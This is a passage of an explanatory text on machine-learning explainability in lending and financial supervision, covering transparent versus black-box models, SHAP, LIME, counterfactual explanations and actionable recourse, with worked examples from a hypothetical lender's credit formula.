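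American supervisors now say less about explainability than they used to. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. When a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the handbook called for a judgement on whether the model's explainability was appropriate to its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded that handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring when the new guidance came out. The agencies said they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

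### How strict supervisors should be

Before the American rules changed, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk rules from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mentioned explainability. In the others it was implicit, because a board can't challenge a model that nobody can explain to it, and a reviewer can't confirm a model's logic without knowing what it is.

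Some argue that if supervisors read these rules strictly, some complex models will fail to meet them, because nobody can conclusively attribute a deep neural network's output to particular combinations of inputs. The rules also demand closer scrutiny of riskier models, and complexity is one source of risk, so models that are hard to explain face the most demanding requirements for explanation.

They propose letting banks give up some explainability for better performance, under certain conditions. The builder would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing the two in varied scenarios. The complex model would have to be unambiguously and significantly better, with only a limited loss of explainability. The bank would then add safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme conditions.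 For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could allow complex methods only for some types of exposure, or set a stricter minimum for the results.

The argument against a ban is that if a neural network predicts defaults better, a bank that can't use it will make more bad loans and refuse more people who would have repaid.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute for the view that complex models aren't always more accurate than interpretable ones, which supports a strict approach. Test results can also be misleading. If a supervisor had compared the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied with a simpler model, using only X-rays from the network's original sources, the supervisor might well have granted the waiver. The proposal's requirement for varied scenarios would help, but only if someone thought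 to include X-rays from a different hospital.

The safeguards have a similar weakness. A human overseer who can't tell why a model refused an applicant has little basis for overruling it. A circuit breaker responds to extremes, so it may never be triggered by a small, steady bias against one group. Firms can't rely on post hoc explanations to solve these problems, since the explanations may be unstable or unfaithful. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says firms must not treat a bought-in model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations.

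The argument for flexibility is strongest for internal uses with quick, measurable results, such as forecasting how much cash a branch will need. It is much weaker for refusing loans. A supervisor could excuse a bank from fully explaining a credit model, but Regulation B would still require the bank to give the applicant accurate reasons for a refusal, however well the model predicts.

Supervisors also need a way to check what banks tell them. The Hong Kong innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is leading *Project Noor* with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The project aims to build a prototype that lets supervisors examine a bank's model themselves, for example to see which factors influenced a decision, how sensitive the decision was to changes, and whether the model treats similar customers alike. Banks would remain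 responsible for explaining their models, and the project does not aim to set standards. Its tools would use existing explanation methods, so supervisors would still have to ask whether the results were faithful to the model. In August 2025 the BIS listed the project as ongoing, with the prototype still to come.

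## Choosing a method and measuring what each input contributed

Auditors, supervisors and rejected applicants need explanations that match what the model computed. A company therefore first chooses between a transparent model, whose formula provides such explanations directly, and a black box, which needs a post hoc method such as SHAP or LIME.

### The argument for transparent models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for using transparent models in high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or credit. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the black box and make it unnecessary. If a simple explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one case in ten, and a loan representative can't tell which cases those are.

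This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model, and weaker against feature attributions, which only divide one score among the inputs. Rudin answers that many explanation methods compute summaries of a model's predictions, and that people should call them summaries or trends.

An imitation can also match a model's predictions but misrepresent the reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation can use race even if the original does not.

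Rudin also calls it a myth that transparent models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results and then correcting the data. She concedes that businesses have a reason to prefer black boxes, since a company can hardly charge for a few rules that anyone can copy. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but by her account three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest equally well.

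### How an additive model works

A transparent model doesn't have to be as simple as the lender's formula. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = constant + g₁(income) + g₂(card utilisation) + g₃(months since missed payment)

Training fits each function g to the data. In the lender's formula, all three are straight lines. In an additive model, the utilisation curve could stay flat up to 30% and then fall steeply. An analyst can plot each curve and read off how much any applicant gains or loses from that feature.

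The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern additive model from Microsoft Research. It builds a curve for each feature by adding up many tiny decision trees that use only that feature. Training cycles through the features repeatedly, and each new tree corrects a little of the remaining error. Because the prediction is a plain sum, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM's local explanations as exact.

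Adding up one curve per feature is also the model's main limitation. If high utilisation were a bad sign only for people with low incomes, separate curves for income and utilisation couldn't show that. An EBM can add terms for pairs of features, each of which an analyst can still view as a grid of colours, but it can't capture patterns that involve four or five features at once.

### What transparency costs in accuracy

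Several comparisons on tabular data (data in rows and columns) support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither kind of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features, but their advantage shrank over the years.

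In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), an EBM had the highest average AUC across 40 datasets, at 0.9188. Two gradient-boosted tree models, LightGBM and XGBoost, averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168. However, 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and the EBM's lead came from those. On the other 24, the published averages imply that all three models scored about 0.908 or 0.909.

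The best evidence for the other side comes from Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, who tested 16 models on 51 datasets that they had selected by hand from 1,053. Their ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about four datasets in five. But the size of the loss varies enormously, as these results after tuning show:

| Task | Measure | EBM | Best gradient-boosted trees | Linear or logistic regression |
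|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious late payment on consumer credit | AUC (higher is better) | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.841 |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.745 |
| Risk on home equity credit | AUC | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
| Employees' access rights at Amazon | AUC | 0.842 | 0.883 | 0.851 |
| House prices in Miami | Error (lower is better) | 9,823 | 7,847 | 17,554 |

On the consumer credit data, the boosted trees' advantage of 0.002 means they would correctly rank about two more pairs in every 1,000, where each pair has one borrower who fell behind and one who didn't. Few lenders could justify a black box for so small a gain. The EBM's loss of accuracy is much harder to accept on the Miami data, where its error was 25% higher. The loss was about as large on a dataset of protein structures. For images, Rudin herself accepts that deep learning brings major gains, though she thinks developers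 can build some interpretability into those models too.

So Rudin seems to be right about credit, but her claim doesn't hold for tabular data in general. A lender can test the claim on its own data by training an EBM and a black box and comparing them. Ideally, the comparison would use applicants from a later period, because Erickson and colleagues used only datasets for which a random split was appropriate.

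It should also try more than one transparent model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities such as prices, but no method was consistently best at classification, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best.

### Dividing a score among the features

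Suppose the lender chooses a black-box model anyway, or buys one. The lender then has a score for the refused applicant and wants to know how much each feature contributed to it.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. As *RoSHAP* (2026) puts it in words, each feature receives its average marginal contribution over all coalitions, meaning all the sets of other features that it could join. For feature i, the formula is:

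φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is how much the output changes once i is also known. The first bracket weights that change by the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set.

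The same calculation can be pictured as revealing the applicant's features one at a time and recording how much the score changes at each step. A feature's contribution is the average change it produces across every possible order.

A model can't compute a score with the income left blank, so removing a feature means replacing its value. The simplest replacement is a fixed baseline, such as the average applicant's income of 40 thousand. More often, the software substitutes incomes from a sample of real applicants and averages the resulting scores. For a linear score like z, both methods give the same result.

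With every feature removed, the refused applicant has the average applicant's z of 1.2. Revealing the income of 30 thousand lowers z by 0.5, the utilisation of 60% lowers it by 1.2, and the 20 months since the last missed payment lower it by 0.4. The order makes no difference because z is a plain sum. The three Shapley values add up to −2.1, the difference between the applicant's z of −0.9 and the average applicant's 1.2.

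The order does matter for the approval probability, because the logistic function bends. Revealing income first lowers the probability by 10 percentage points, but revealing it straight after utilisation lowers it by 12. The Shapley value averages over all six orders:

| | On the z scale | On the probability scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 1.2 | 77% |
| Income | −0.5 | −11 points |
| Card utilisation | −1.2 | −28 points |
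| Months since missed payment | −0.4 | −9 points |
| **Refused applicant** | **−0.9** | **29%** |

Both columns are correct, and the contributions in each add up to the full gap. This property, called local accuracy, is one reason for SHAP's popularity. Another is consistency, which means that if a new version of the model relies more on a feature in every coalition, the feature's attribution can't fall. Readers still have to check which scale a chart uses, since −0.5 on the z scale doesn't mean the applicant lost half their chances.

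### TreeSHAP

Three features form eight coalitions, but 20 form about a million and 30 about a billion. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, usually tries a sample of the coalitions and estimates the rest.

Gradient-boosted trees allow a much faster calculation. Such a model adds the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. A tree with eight leaves has only eight possible outputs, and each depends on the few features along the path to that leaf. TreeSHAP, the algorithm for these models, uses the paths to work out how much each leaf contributes over all coalitions without listing them. It then adds the results for all the trees.

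According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time, so the work no longer doubles with every extra feature. This makes it practical for a bank to explain every decision. Only the arithmetic is exact, though, and the values still depend on what the analyst substituted for the removed features.

### LIME

For the refused applicant, LIME works in four steps:

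1. Create a few thousand imaginary applicants by randomly changing the income, utilisation and months.
2. Ask the black box for each one's approval probability.
3. Give more weight to the imaginary applicants who are most like the real one.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results and report its coefficients.

Close to the refused applicant, LIME's formula would add about 1 percentage point for each extra thousand of income and 0.8 for each extra month, and subtract about 1.2 for each extra point of utilisation. These coefficients are slopes, which describe how the probability changes with small changes in the inputs. A Shapley value instead compares the applicant with a baseline. If the applicant earned the average 40 thousand, income would have a Shapley value of zero, while LIME would still give it a positive coefficient. Both results would be correct because they measure different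 things, but an analyst comparing the two charts might conclude that one of the methods had failed.

### When the baseline changes the answer

The comparison group a lender uses for its refusal letters is a baseline, and changing it can change which feature ranks first and even reverse the signs of the contributions. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a typical refused applicant, who earns 28 thousand, uses 70% of their credit limit and missed a payment 15 months ago. That person's z is −1.8. Against this baseline, income contributes +0.1, utilisation +0.6 and months +0.2, so every feature appears to help an applicant whom the lender refused.

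Both calculations are correct, but showing an applicant these positive numbers without naming the comparison would be a mistake. Analysts can check how much the results depend on the baseline by repeating the calculation with two or three plausible baselines and noting which signs and rankings change. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them usually needs a comparison with people it approved.

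### When features are correlated

Substituting one feature at a time can produce impossible combinations of values when features are correlated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives age, length of time as a customer, and account balance as examples of correlated features in credit scoring. If the software keeps an applicant's age of 20 but replaces their time as a customer with someone else's 30 years, the resulting applicant could not exist, and the model's prediction may be meaningless.

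Ignoring the correlations in this way is called the interventional approach. The conditional approach borrows values only from people who resemble the applicant on the features already known. This avoids impossible combinations of values, but it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the lender's files also contain the age of the account, which has no weight in the formula but perfectly matches the months since the last missed payment. The interventional approach gives the account age zero credit, while the conditional approach splits the −0.4 into −0.2 for each feature, because knowing either one reveals the other.

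*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using interventional TreeSHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when correlation between features is a meaningful part of the data. The default also fits the law better for American refusal letters, which have to name factors that the lender scored. To check whether correlation is affecting the attributions, an analyst can compute both versions and, if they disagree about a feature, look for others that carry the same information.

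Correlation causes another problem when the company retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Across 20 training runs on the same data that differ only in random seed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and debt-to-income ratio first the other half. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings of this kind.

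Caraker and colleagues proved that no method can always rank features faithfully and keep the same ranking when the model is retrained. When two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce equally good models that rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between models, and one that never changes must be wrong about some of them unless it declares a tie. The proof doesn't depend on how the ranking is computed, so it also applies to transparent models. A transparent model's formula explains its own decisions exactly, but after retraining, the new formula may rely more on the other feature.

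To check whether a ranking is stable, Caraker and colleagues train at least five models with different seeds and measure the difference in importance between two features in each. Suppose that over 25 models, income leads the debt ratio by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.02, so the lead is only one standard error. Caraker and colleagues require 1.96 standard errors to treat a ranking as stable, so they would report a tie here. They found that averaging the importance scores over 25 or more models reduced ranking reversals to below 1%.

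Averaging works well for a global ranking, but not for a refusal letter. If one model refused the applicant, the average over 25 models partly describes 24 others that had no role in the decision. The lender could instead score applicants with the average z of all 25. The averaged Shapley values would then faithfully explain that score, because the Shapley values of an average are the averages of the separate Shapley values. The lender would have to run and maintain 25 models, but that may still cost less than defending a reason that depends on a random seed.

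A company that bought its model can't retrain it. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes replacing each Shapley value with an interval to measure robustness. The method relies on the Shapley value in a tree model being a weighted sum of the values at the leaves. A loan representative could reasonably leave out a reason whose interval ran from clearly negative to clearly positive.

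### When LIME changes between runs

LIME generates its imaginary applicants at random, so a second run creates different ones and fits a slightly different formula. The data scientist in Hong and colleagues' study complained about this volatility. An analyst can easily detect it by running LIME ten times on the same case with different seeds and checking whether the top features or their signs change.

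More samples usually help. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, increased the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing significantly, and settled on 3,000 for their tabular data. The analyst also chooses how quickly the weights fall with distance. If they fall slowly, the neighbourhood is wide and can include cases where the black box behaves differently. It is worth repeating the runs with a narrower and a wider neighbourhood, and checking how closely the linear formula matches the black box's predictions in each.

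### When methods disagree

Many analysts use several explanation methods as a safeguard. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. All but one thought the feature scores weren't comparable between methods.

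Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If SHAP's top two features are utilisation and income, and LIME's are utilisation and months, their feature agreement is one half. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both explanations.

They then applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset contained the COMPAS scores of 4,937 defendants and had seven features. Another contained the records of 1,000 German loan applicants and had 20 features. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, possibly because it has more features. On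 news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs.

On images, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that score individual pixels showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

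Some of this disagreement is harmless, because slopes and comparisons with a baseline should differ. The way people choose between conflicting explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%), and that one explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's often-quoted figure of 86% with no principled solution refers to 12 of these 14 people.

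Choosing a method by intuition is especially risky because it favours explanations that make a faulty model look sensible. A radiologist who preferred the explanation that pointed to the lungs would have missed that the pneumonia network relied on which hospital the X-ray came from.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This would spare analysts some confusion, but methods can agree and still be wrong. It is better to decide which question the explanation must answer, drop the methods that answer a different one, and test the rest against the model.

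### Deleting the top features

The most direct test of an attribution is to delete the feature it ranks first and measure how the score changes. Setting the refused applicant's utilisation to the average 40% raises z from −0.9 to 0.3 and the approval probability from 29% to 57%. Doing the same with income raises the probability only to 40%, and with months to 38%. The order of these effects matches the Shapley values. If deleting the top-ranked feature had changed the score less than deleting one at random, the analyst would have had good reason to reject the explanation.

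Deleting a feature for the test requires a substitute value, just as computing a Shapley value does. If the substitute creates combinations of values that no real person could have, both the attribution and the test can go wrong in the same way, so the test can miss the error. Analysts should therefore repeat the test with a different substitute.

A stricter version is "Remove and Retrain", which Krishna and colleagues credit to Hooker and colleagues. The analyst retrains the model without the top features and measures the loss in accuracy. This avoids impossible inputs, but it requires access to the training process, and the retrained model differs from the original. If income and the debt ratio carry the same information, removing income may barely reduce accuracy even though the original model relied on it heavily.

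An even simpler precaution is to try the whole procedure on a model whose input contributions are already known. If a team's software doesn't return −0.5, −1.2 and −0.4 for the lender's formula, the team has probably set the wrong baseline or scale, and should find the mistake before explaining a neural network.

### Which method for which question

The table pairs each common question with a method and the main risk of using it. The methods include counterfactual explanations and effect plots, which show how a model's output changes with one feature.

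| Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Can we avoid a black box altogether? | Train an EBM and a black box, and compare them on recent cases | A large loss of accuracy on some tasks |
| Why did this applicant score lower than those we approved? | Shapley values against approved applicants, using TreeSHAP for tree models | A different baseline can change the order and the signs |
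| How would the score react to small changes in this case? | LIME | Results vary with the seed and the size of the neighbourhood |
| Which features matter most overall? | Average size of the Shapley values over many cases, repeated for several retrained models | Correlated features swap places |
| Why did a supplier's model, which we can't inspect, give this score? | KernelSHAP or LIME | Estimates that are hard to check without access to the model |
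| How does the output change as one feature rises? | An effect plot | An average curve can hide opposite effects in different groups |
| What would have changed the decision? | A counterfactual explanation | The suggested change may be impossible for the person |

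## Computing a counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation shows how far the refused applicant's card utilisation would have to fall before the lender approved the loan, whereas its Shapley value shows only that it took 28 percentage points off the approval probability. To compute a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would make the model approve the loan. The size of a change can be measured in several ways, so two programs can give the same applicant different advice.

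### The nearest approved applicant

The standard formulation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights until the predictions fit. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the data. For an applicant with features x, they look for the altered features x′ that minimise:

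λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered applicant and y′ is the target output, which is 50% for the lender. The squared term is the prediction loss, which grows as the output gets further from the target. The distance d measures how much the altered applicant differs from the real one, and λ sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance.

For any fixed λ, the search stops slightly short of the target because the last improvement isn't worth the extra distance. With λ at 100, the best answer for the refused applicant is a utilisation of 46.1%, which gives a probability of 48.3%, so the applicant would still be refused. With λ at 1,000, the best utilisation is 45.1%. Wachter and colleagues repeat the search with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target. A lender would still have to check that the final answer crosses the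 threshold.

Distance needs a common scale, since nobody can add thousands of income to percentage points of utilisation. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's typical spread and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To compute it for income, take the gap between each person's income and the median income, then find the median of those gaps. A few very rich applicants hardly affect it. Suppose the spreads among the lender's applicants are 10 thousand for income, 20 points for utilisation and 12 months for the time since the last missed payment. The applicant's z is −0.9, so each change in the table adds exactly 0.9:

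| Change | New value | Typical spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 18 thousand | 48 thousand | 10 | 1.8 |
| Card utilisation down by 15 points | 45% | 20 | 0.75 |
| Months since missed payment up by 22.5 | 42.5 months | 12 | 1.875 |

Lowering utilisation is the nearest change by a wide margin. No mixture of changes is nearer, because moving utilisation by one typical spread adds 1.2 to z, compared with 0.5 for income and 0.48 for months. This is why adding up the scaled changes without squaring them tends to produce answers that change only a few features. If the lender squared the scaled changes before adding them, the nearest answer would be to earn 2.3 thousand more, lower utilisation by 11.2 points and wait 2.7 months. That is harder to put in a letter, although some applicants might find three modest changes easier than one large one.

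Scaling the distance matters even more than squaring it. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. The unscaled squared distance counted one grade point the same as one exam point, so the counterfactual that raised this student's prediction to average required a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends around 4. With the MAD-scaled distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

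### A greedy search

Wachter and colleagues use an optimiser that follows slopes, meaning how fast the output changes as each input changes. Decision trees have no useful slopes, because their output jumps from one value to another. Gomez, Holter and colleagues (2020), in *ViCE*, present a tool for displaying counterfactuals whose search needs only the model's outputs. They adapted it from an algorithm that Martens and Provost designed for text documents, where each feature is a word that is either present or absent. The search works like this:

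1. Divide the range of each feature into bins. ViCE uses ten, eight for ordinary values and two for extreme ones.
2. Move each feature one bin up and one bin down, and ask the model for the new probability each time. Skip any feature that the user has locked.
3. Keep the single move that brings the probability closest to flipping the decision.
4. Repeat from the new position until the decision flips or the search reaches its limits. ViCE changes at most five features and moves none of them by more than five bins.

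Suppose the lender's bins are 5 thousand wide for income, 10 points for utilisation and 6 months for the time since a missed payment. The table shows the probability after each move that raises it, and omits the opposite moves, which all lower it.

| Round | Income up one bin | Utilisation down one bin | Months up one bin | Move kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 43% | 34% | Utilisation from 60% to 50% |
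| 2 | 49% | 57% | 49% | Utilisation from 50% to 40% |

The search stops at a utilisation of 40% because the probability there is above the threshold. But 45% would have been just enough, so the applicant would repay a third more debt than necessary. The program can fix this by searching again inside the last bin to find the 45% value.

An applicant who can't pay down their cards can lock utilisation. The search then selects income over months by a narrow margin in every round, and raises income from 30 thousand to 50 thousand in four steps. The probability rises from 29% to 34%, 40%, 46% and 52%. This answer also overshoots, since 48 thousand would be enough.

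A more serious drawback of looking only one move ahead is that the search can't detect changes that help only in combination. A decision tree might, for example, approve people only if their utilisation is below 55% and their income is above 32 thousand, and give everyone else the same low probability. Moving either feature by one bin would then leave the refused applicant's probability unchanged, so the search would have no basis for choosing a move, even though making both would flip the decision.

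Gomez, Holter and colleagues (2021) extended the search to categorical features in *AdViCE*, a later tool for comparing groups of cases. They acknowledge that more sophisticated methods exist, but theirs is easy to program, fast and compatible with any model, and users can add their own constraints. These advantages suit someone exploring a model but are less reassuring for someone whose loan depends on the result.

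A case from the ViCE paper shows why. The model gave a homeowner applying for a credit line a 29% probability of being a good risk. The first change ViCE found was a sizeable increase in satisfactory accounts and in the months since the last delinquency, with slightly more credit inquiries. Gomez and colleagues then locked the features that depend on time, in case the homeowner was in a hurry. The next result was a longer average account history, which also takes time, so they locked that as well, and the search found nothing. Because the search is greedy, this result doesn't show whether there was no other route to approval or the limit of five bins was too tight.

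### What makes an answer usable

A usable counterfactual has to do more than flip the decision. It should change few features, because a person can't easily act on a list of fifteen. It should change only features that the person can influence, and only in directions that are possible. The resulting profile must also be one that a real person could have. When Wachter and colleagues applied their method to law school data, it produced counterfactuals for two Black students in which the student had a higher exam score and was white. This is important information about the model, but it is useless as advice because the students can't change their race.

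Users also benefit from a choice, since the nearest change may be out of reach for a reason the lender knows nothing about. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a method that finds several counterfactuals at once. It minimises:

average prediction loss + λ₁ × average distance from the applicant − λ₂ × diversity

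DiCE measures the diversity of a set of counterfactuals by the determinant of a matrix whose entry for each pair is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For two counterfactuals at distance D, the determinant is 1 − 1 / (1 + D)². It is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

We can compare two pairs of answers for the refused applicant, using the same scaled distances as before. In the first pair, one answer lowers utilisation to 45% and the other lowers it to 44%. They are 0.05 apart, which gives a diversity of 0.09. In the second pair, one answer lowers utilisation to 45% and the other raises income to 48 thousand. They are 2.55 apart, which gives a diversity of 0.92. The second pair is further from the applicant on average, at 1.275 instead of 0.775. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1, so the extra distance raises the objective by 0.25 and the extra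 diversity lowers it by 0.83. The prediction loss is almost the same for both pairs, so DiCE, which minimises the objective, would choose the second.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets. Nearly all its counterfactuals flipped the prediction, even when they asked for ten per case, whereas methods without the diversity term increasingly returned duplicates or failures. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were farther from the original person.

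Counterfactuals can differ from one another and still be impossible to achieve. One borrower in data from LendingClub, an online lender, had an income of about $70,000 and a credit history of 26 years, and the model predicted a default. In one of DiCE's alternatives, the borrower earned about $83,000, lived in Texas instead of New York, had a credit history of 23 years and had a loan grade of A instead of D. Nobody can shorten their credit history by three years, and LendingClub assigns the grade itself. In census data on income, nearly 80% of the counterfactuals changed the person's education, and more than a third of those were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age.

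Mothilal and colleagues remove such answers afterwards with rules, for example that education can't decrease and that gaining more education requires a higher age. Someone who knows the field has to write those rules. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead changes the model's training objective, which is meant to make its counterfactuals plausible and actionable from the start. Only a company that trains its own models can use this method.

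### Proving that a way to approval exists

A rejected applicant may want to know whether anything they do could change the decision. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the desired outcome from a fixed model by altering features they can act on. They look for the easiest action a that the person can take and that leads the model to approve x + a, where x is the person's current features.

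For linear models like the lender's, Ustun and colleagues turn this into an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which the solver picks from separate options. The options are lists of permitted values, so the number of credit cards can go from 5 to 3 but not to 0.5. The solver either returns the easiest action or proves that no permitted action works. In their experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second per person. The proof covers only the listed values, so they recommend loose limits on features such as income.

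A linear model guarantees recourse to everyone if people can alter every feature and the model doesn't give everyone the same answer. Under the lender's formula, an applicant with no card debt always has a z of at least 0.4, or a probability of at least 60%, because income and months can't be negative. Every refused applicant could therefore get approval by clearing their card debt, although for some that would be a drastic change.

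The guarantee depends on the threshold. If the lender required 80%, z would have to reach 1.39. For someone who earns 15 thousand and has just missed a payment, z would be only 1.15 even with no card debt, so they would have to earn more or wait.

Choices that seem purely technical can remove recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained several logistic regressions on data from 30,000 people with credit cards, changing only a penalty that makes the model use fewer features. The penalty had little effect on the error rate. At low settings everyone had recourse, but at higher settings some people had none, and the median person among the rest had to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles instead of 20. The people without recourse had none because of a feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records recent defaults,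 which people can change by paying on time.

For most black boxes, a program cannot prove that no action would change the prediction. It can fit a linear formula near one case, as LIME does, and use that formula to search for actions. The search may find some, but if it finds none, an action that works may still exist. This is another advantage of transparent models for credit, where the loss of accuracy is often small.

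### When changing one feature moves another

All these methods assume that each feature can change without affecting the others, but in reality the features are connected. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. This applicant's total is $200,000, so the ordinary counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

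Now suppose people in this position save 30% of their salary. The effect of a raise takes three steps to work out:

1. Use the person's current figures to find the part of their balance that salary doesn't explain. Here it is $25,000 minus 30% of $75,000, or $2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recompute everything that depends on salary. The balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, or $28,000.

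The total is now $85,000 plus $140,000, or $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, whereas the ordinary counterfactual required $25,000. By Karimi and colleagues' measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance, which is the nearest ordinary counterfactual. The example ignores the year it would take to save the extra $3,000.

The lender's applicant could benefit in the same way. If every extra thousand of income let them pay off enough debt to lower their utilisation by half a point, each thousand would add 0.08 to z instead of 0.05, so they would need to earn only 11.25 thousand more instead of 18 thousand.

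Connections between features can also undermine a recommended change. Karimi and colleagues describe a team that follows a counterfactual recommendation and moves its rice paddy to a higher elevation. Temperature falls with elevation, so the predicted yield may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues measured the difference for 50 people whom a model had rated as bad risks in the German credit data. The actions from ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than those that accounted for the causal connections when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. In one case, the ordinary advice to a 32-year-old man was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. These percentages depend on the causal model being right, though, and Karimi and colleagues drew the connections themselves and fitted them with simple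 linear regressions.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated this kind of criticism. They argue that building an accurate causal model is difficult, and that requiring companies to build one and explain it to the public would be asking too much. They also point out that counterfactuals help people check their data. If an applicant reads that 45% utilisation would have been enough and knows that theirs is 40%, they have found an error in the lender's records and can contest it without a causal model. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as explanations, but a weaker one of their use as advice, which is what most applicants will take them for.

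### Higher blood pressure as medical advice

The main example in the ViCE paper is a patient whom a model wrongly classified as at risk of diabetes. The patient's age and glucose level were clearly above average. ViCE's counterfactual slightly increased the patient's blood pressure and skin fold thickness. Gomez and colleagues present this as useful to the user because it shows what would have to change for the model to classify the patient as healthy.

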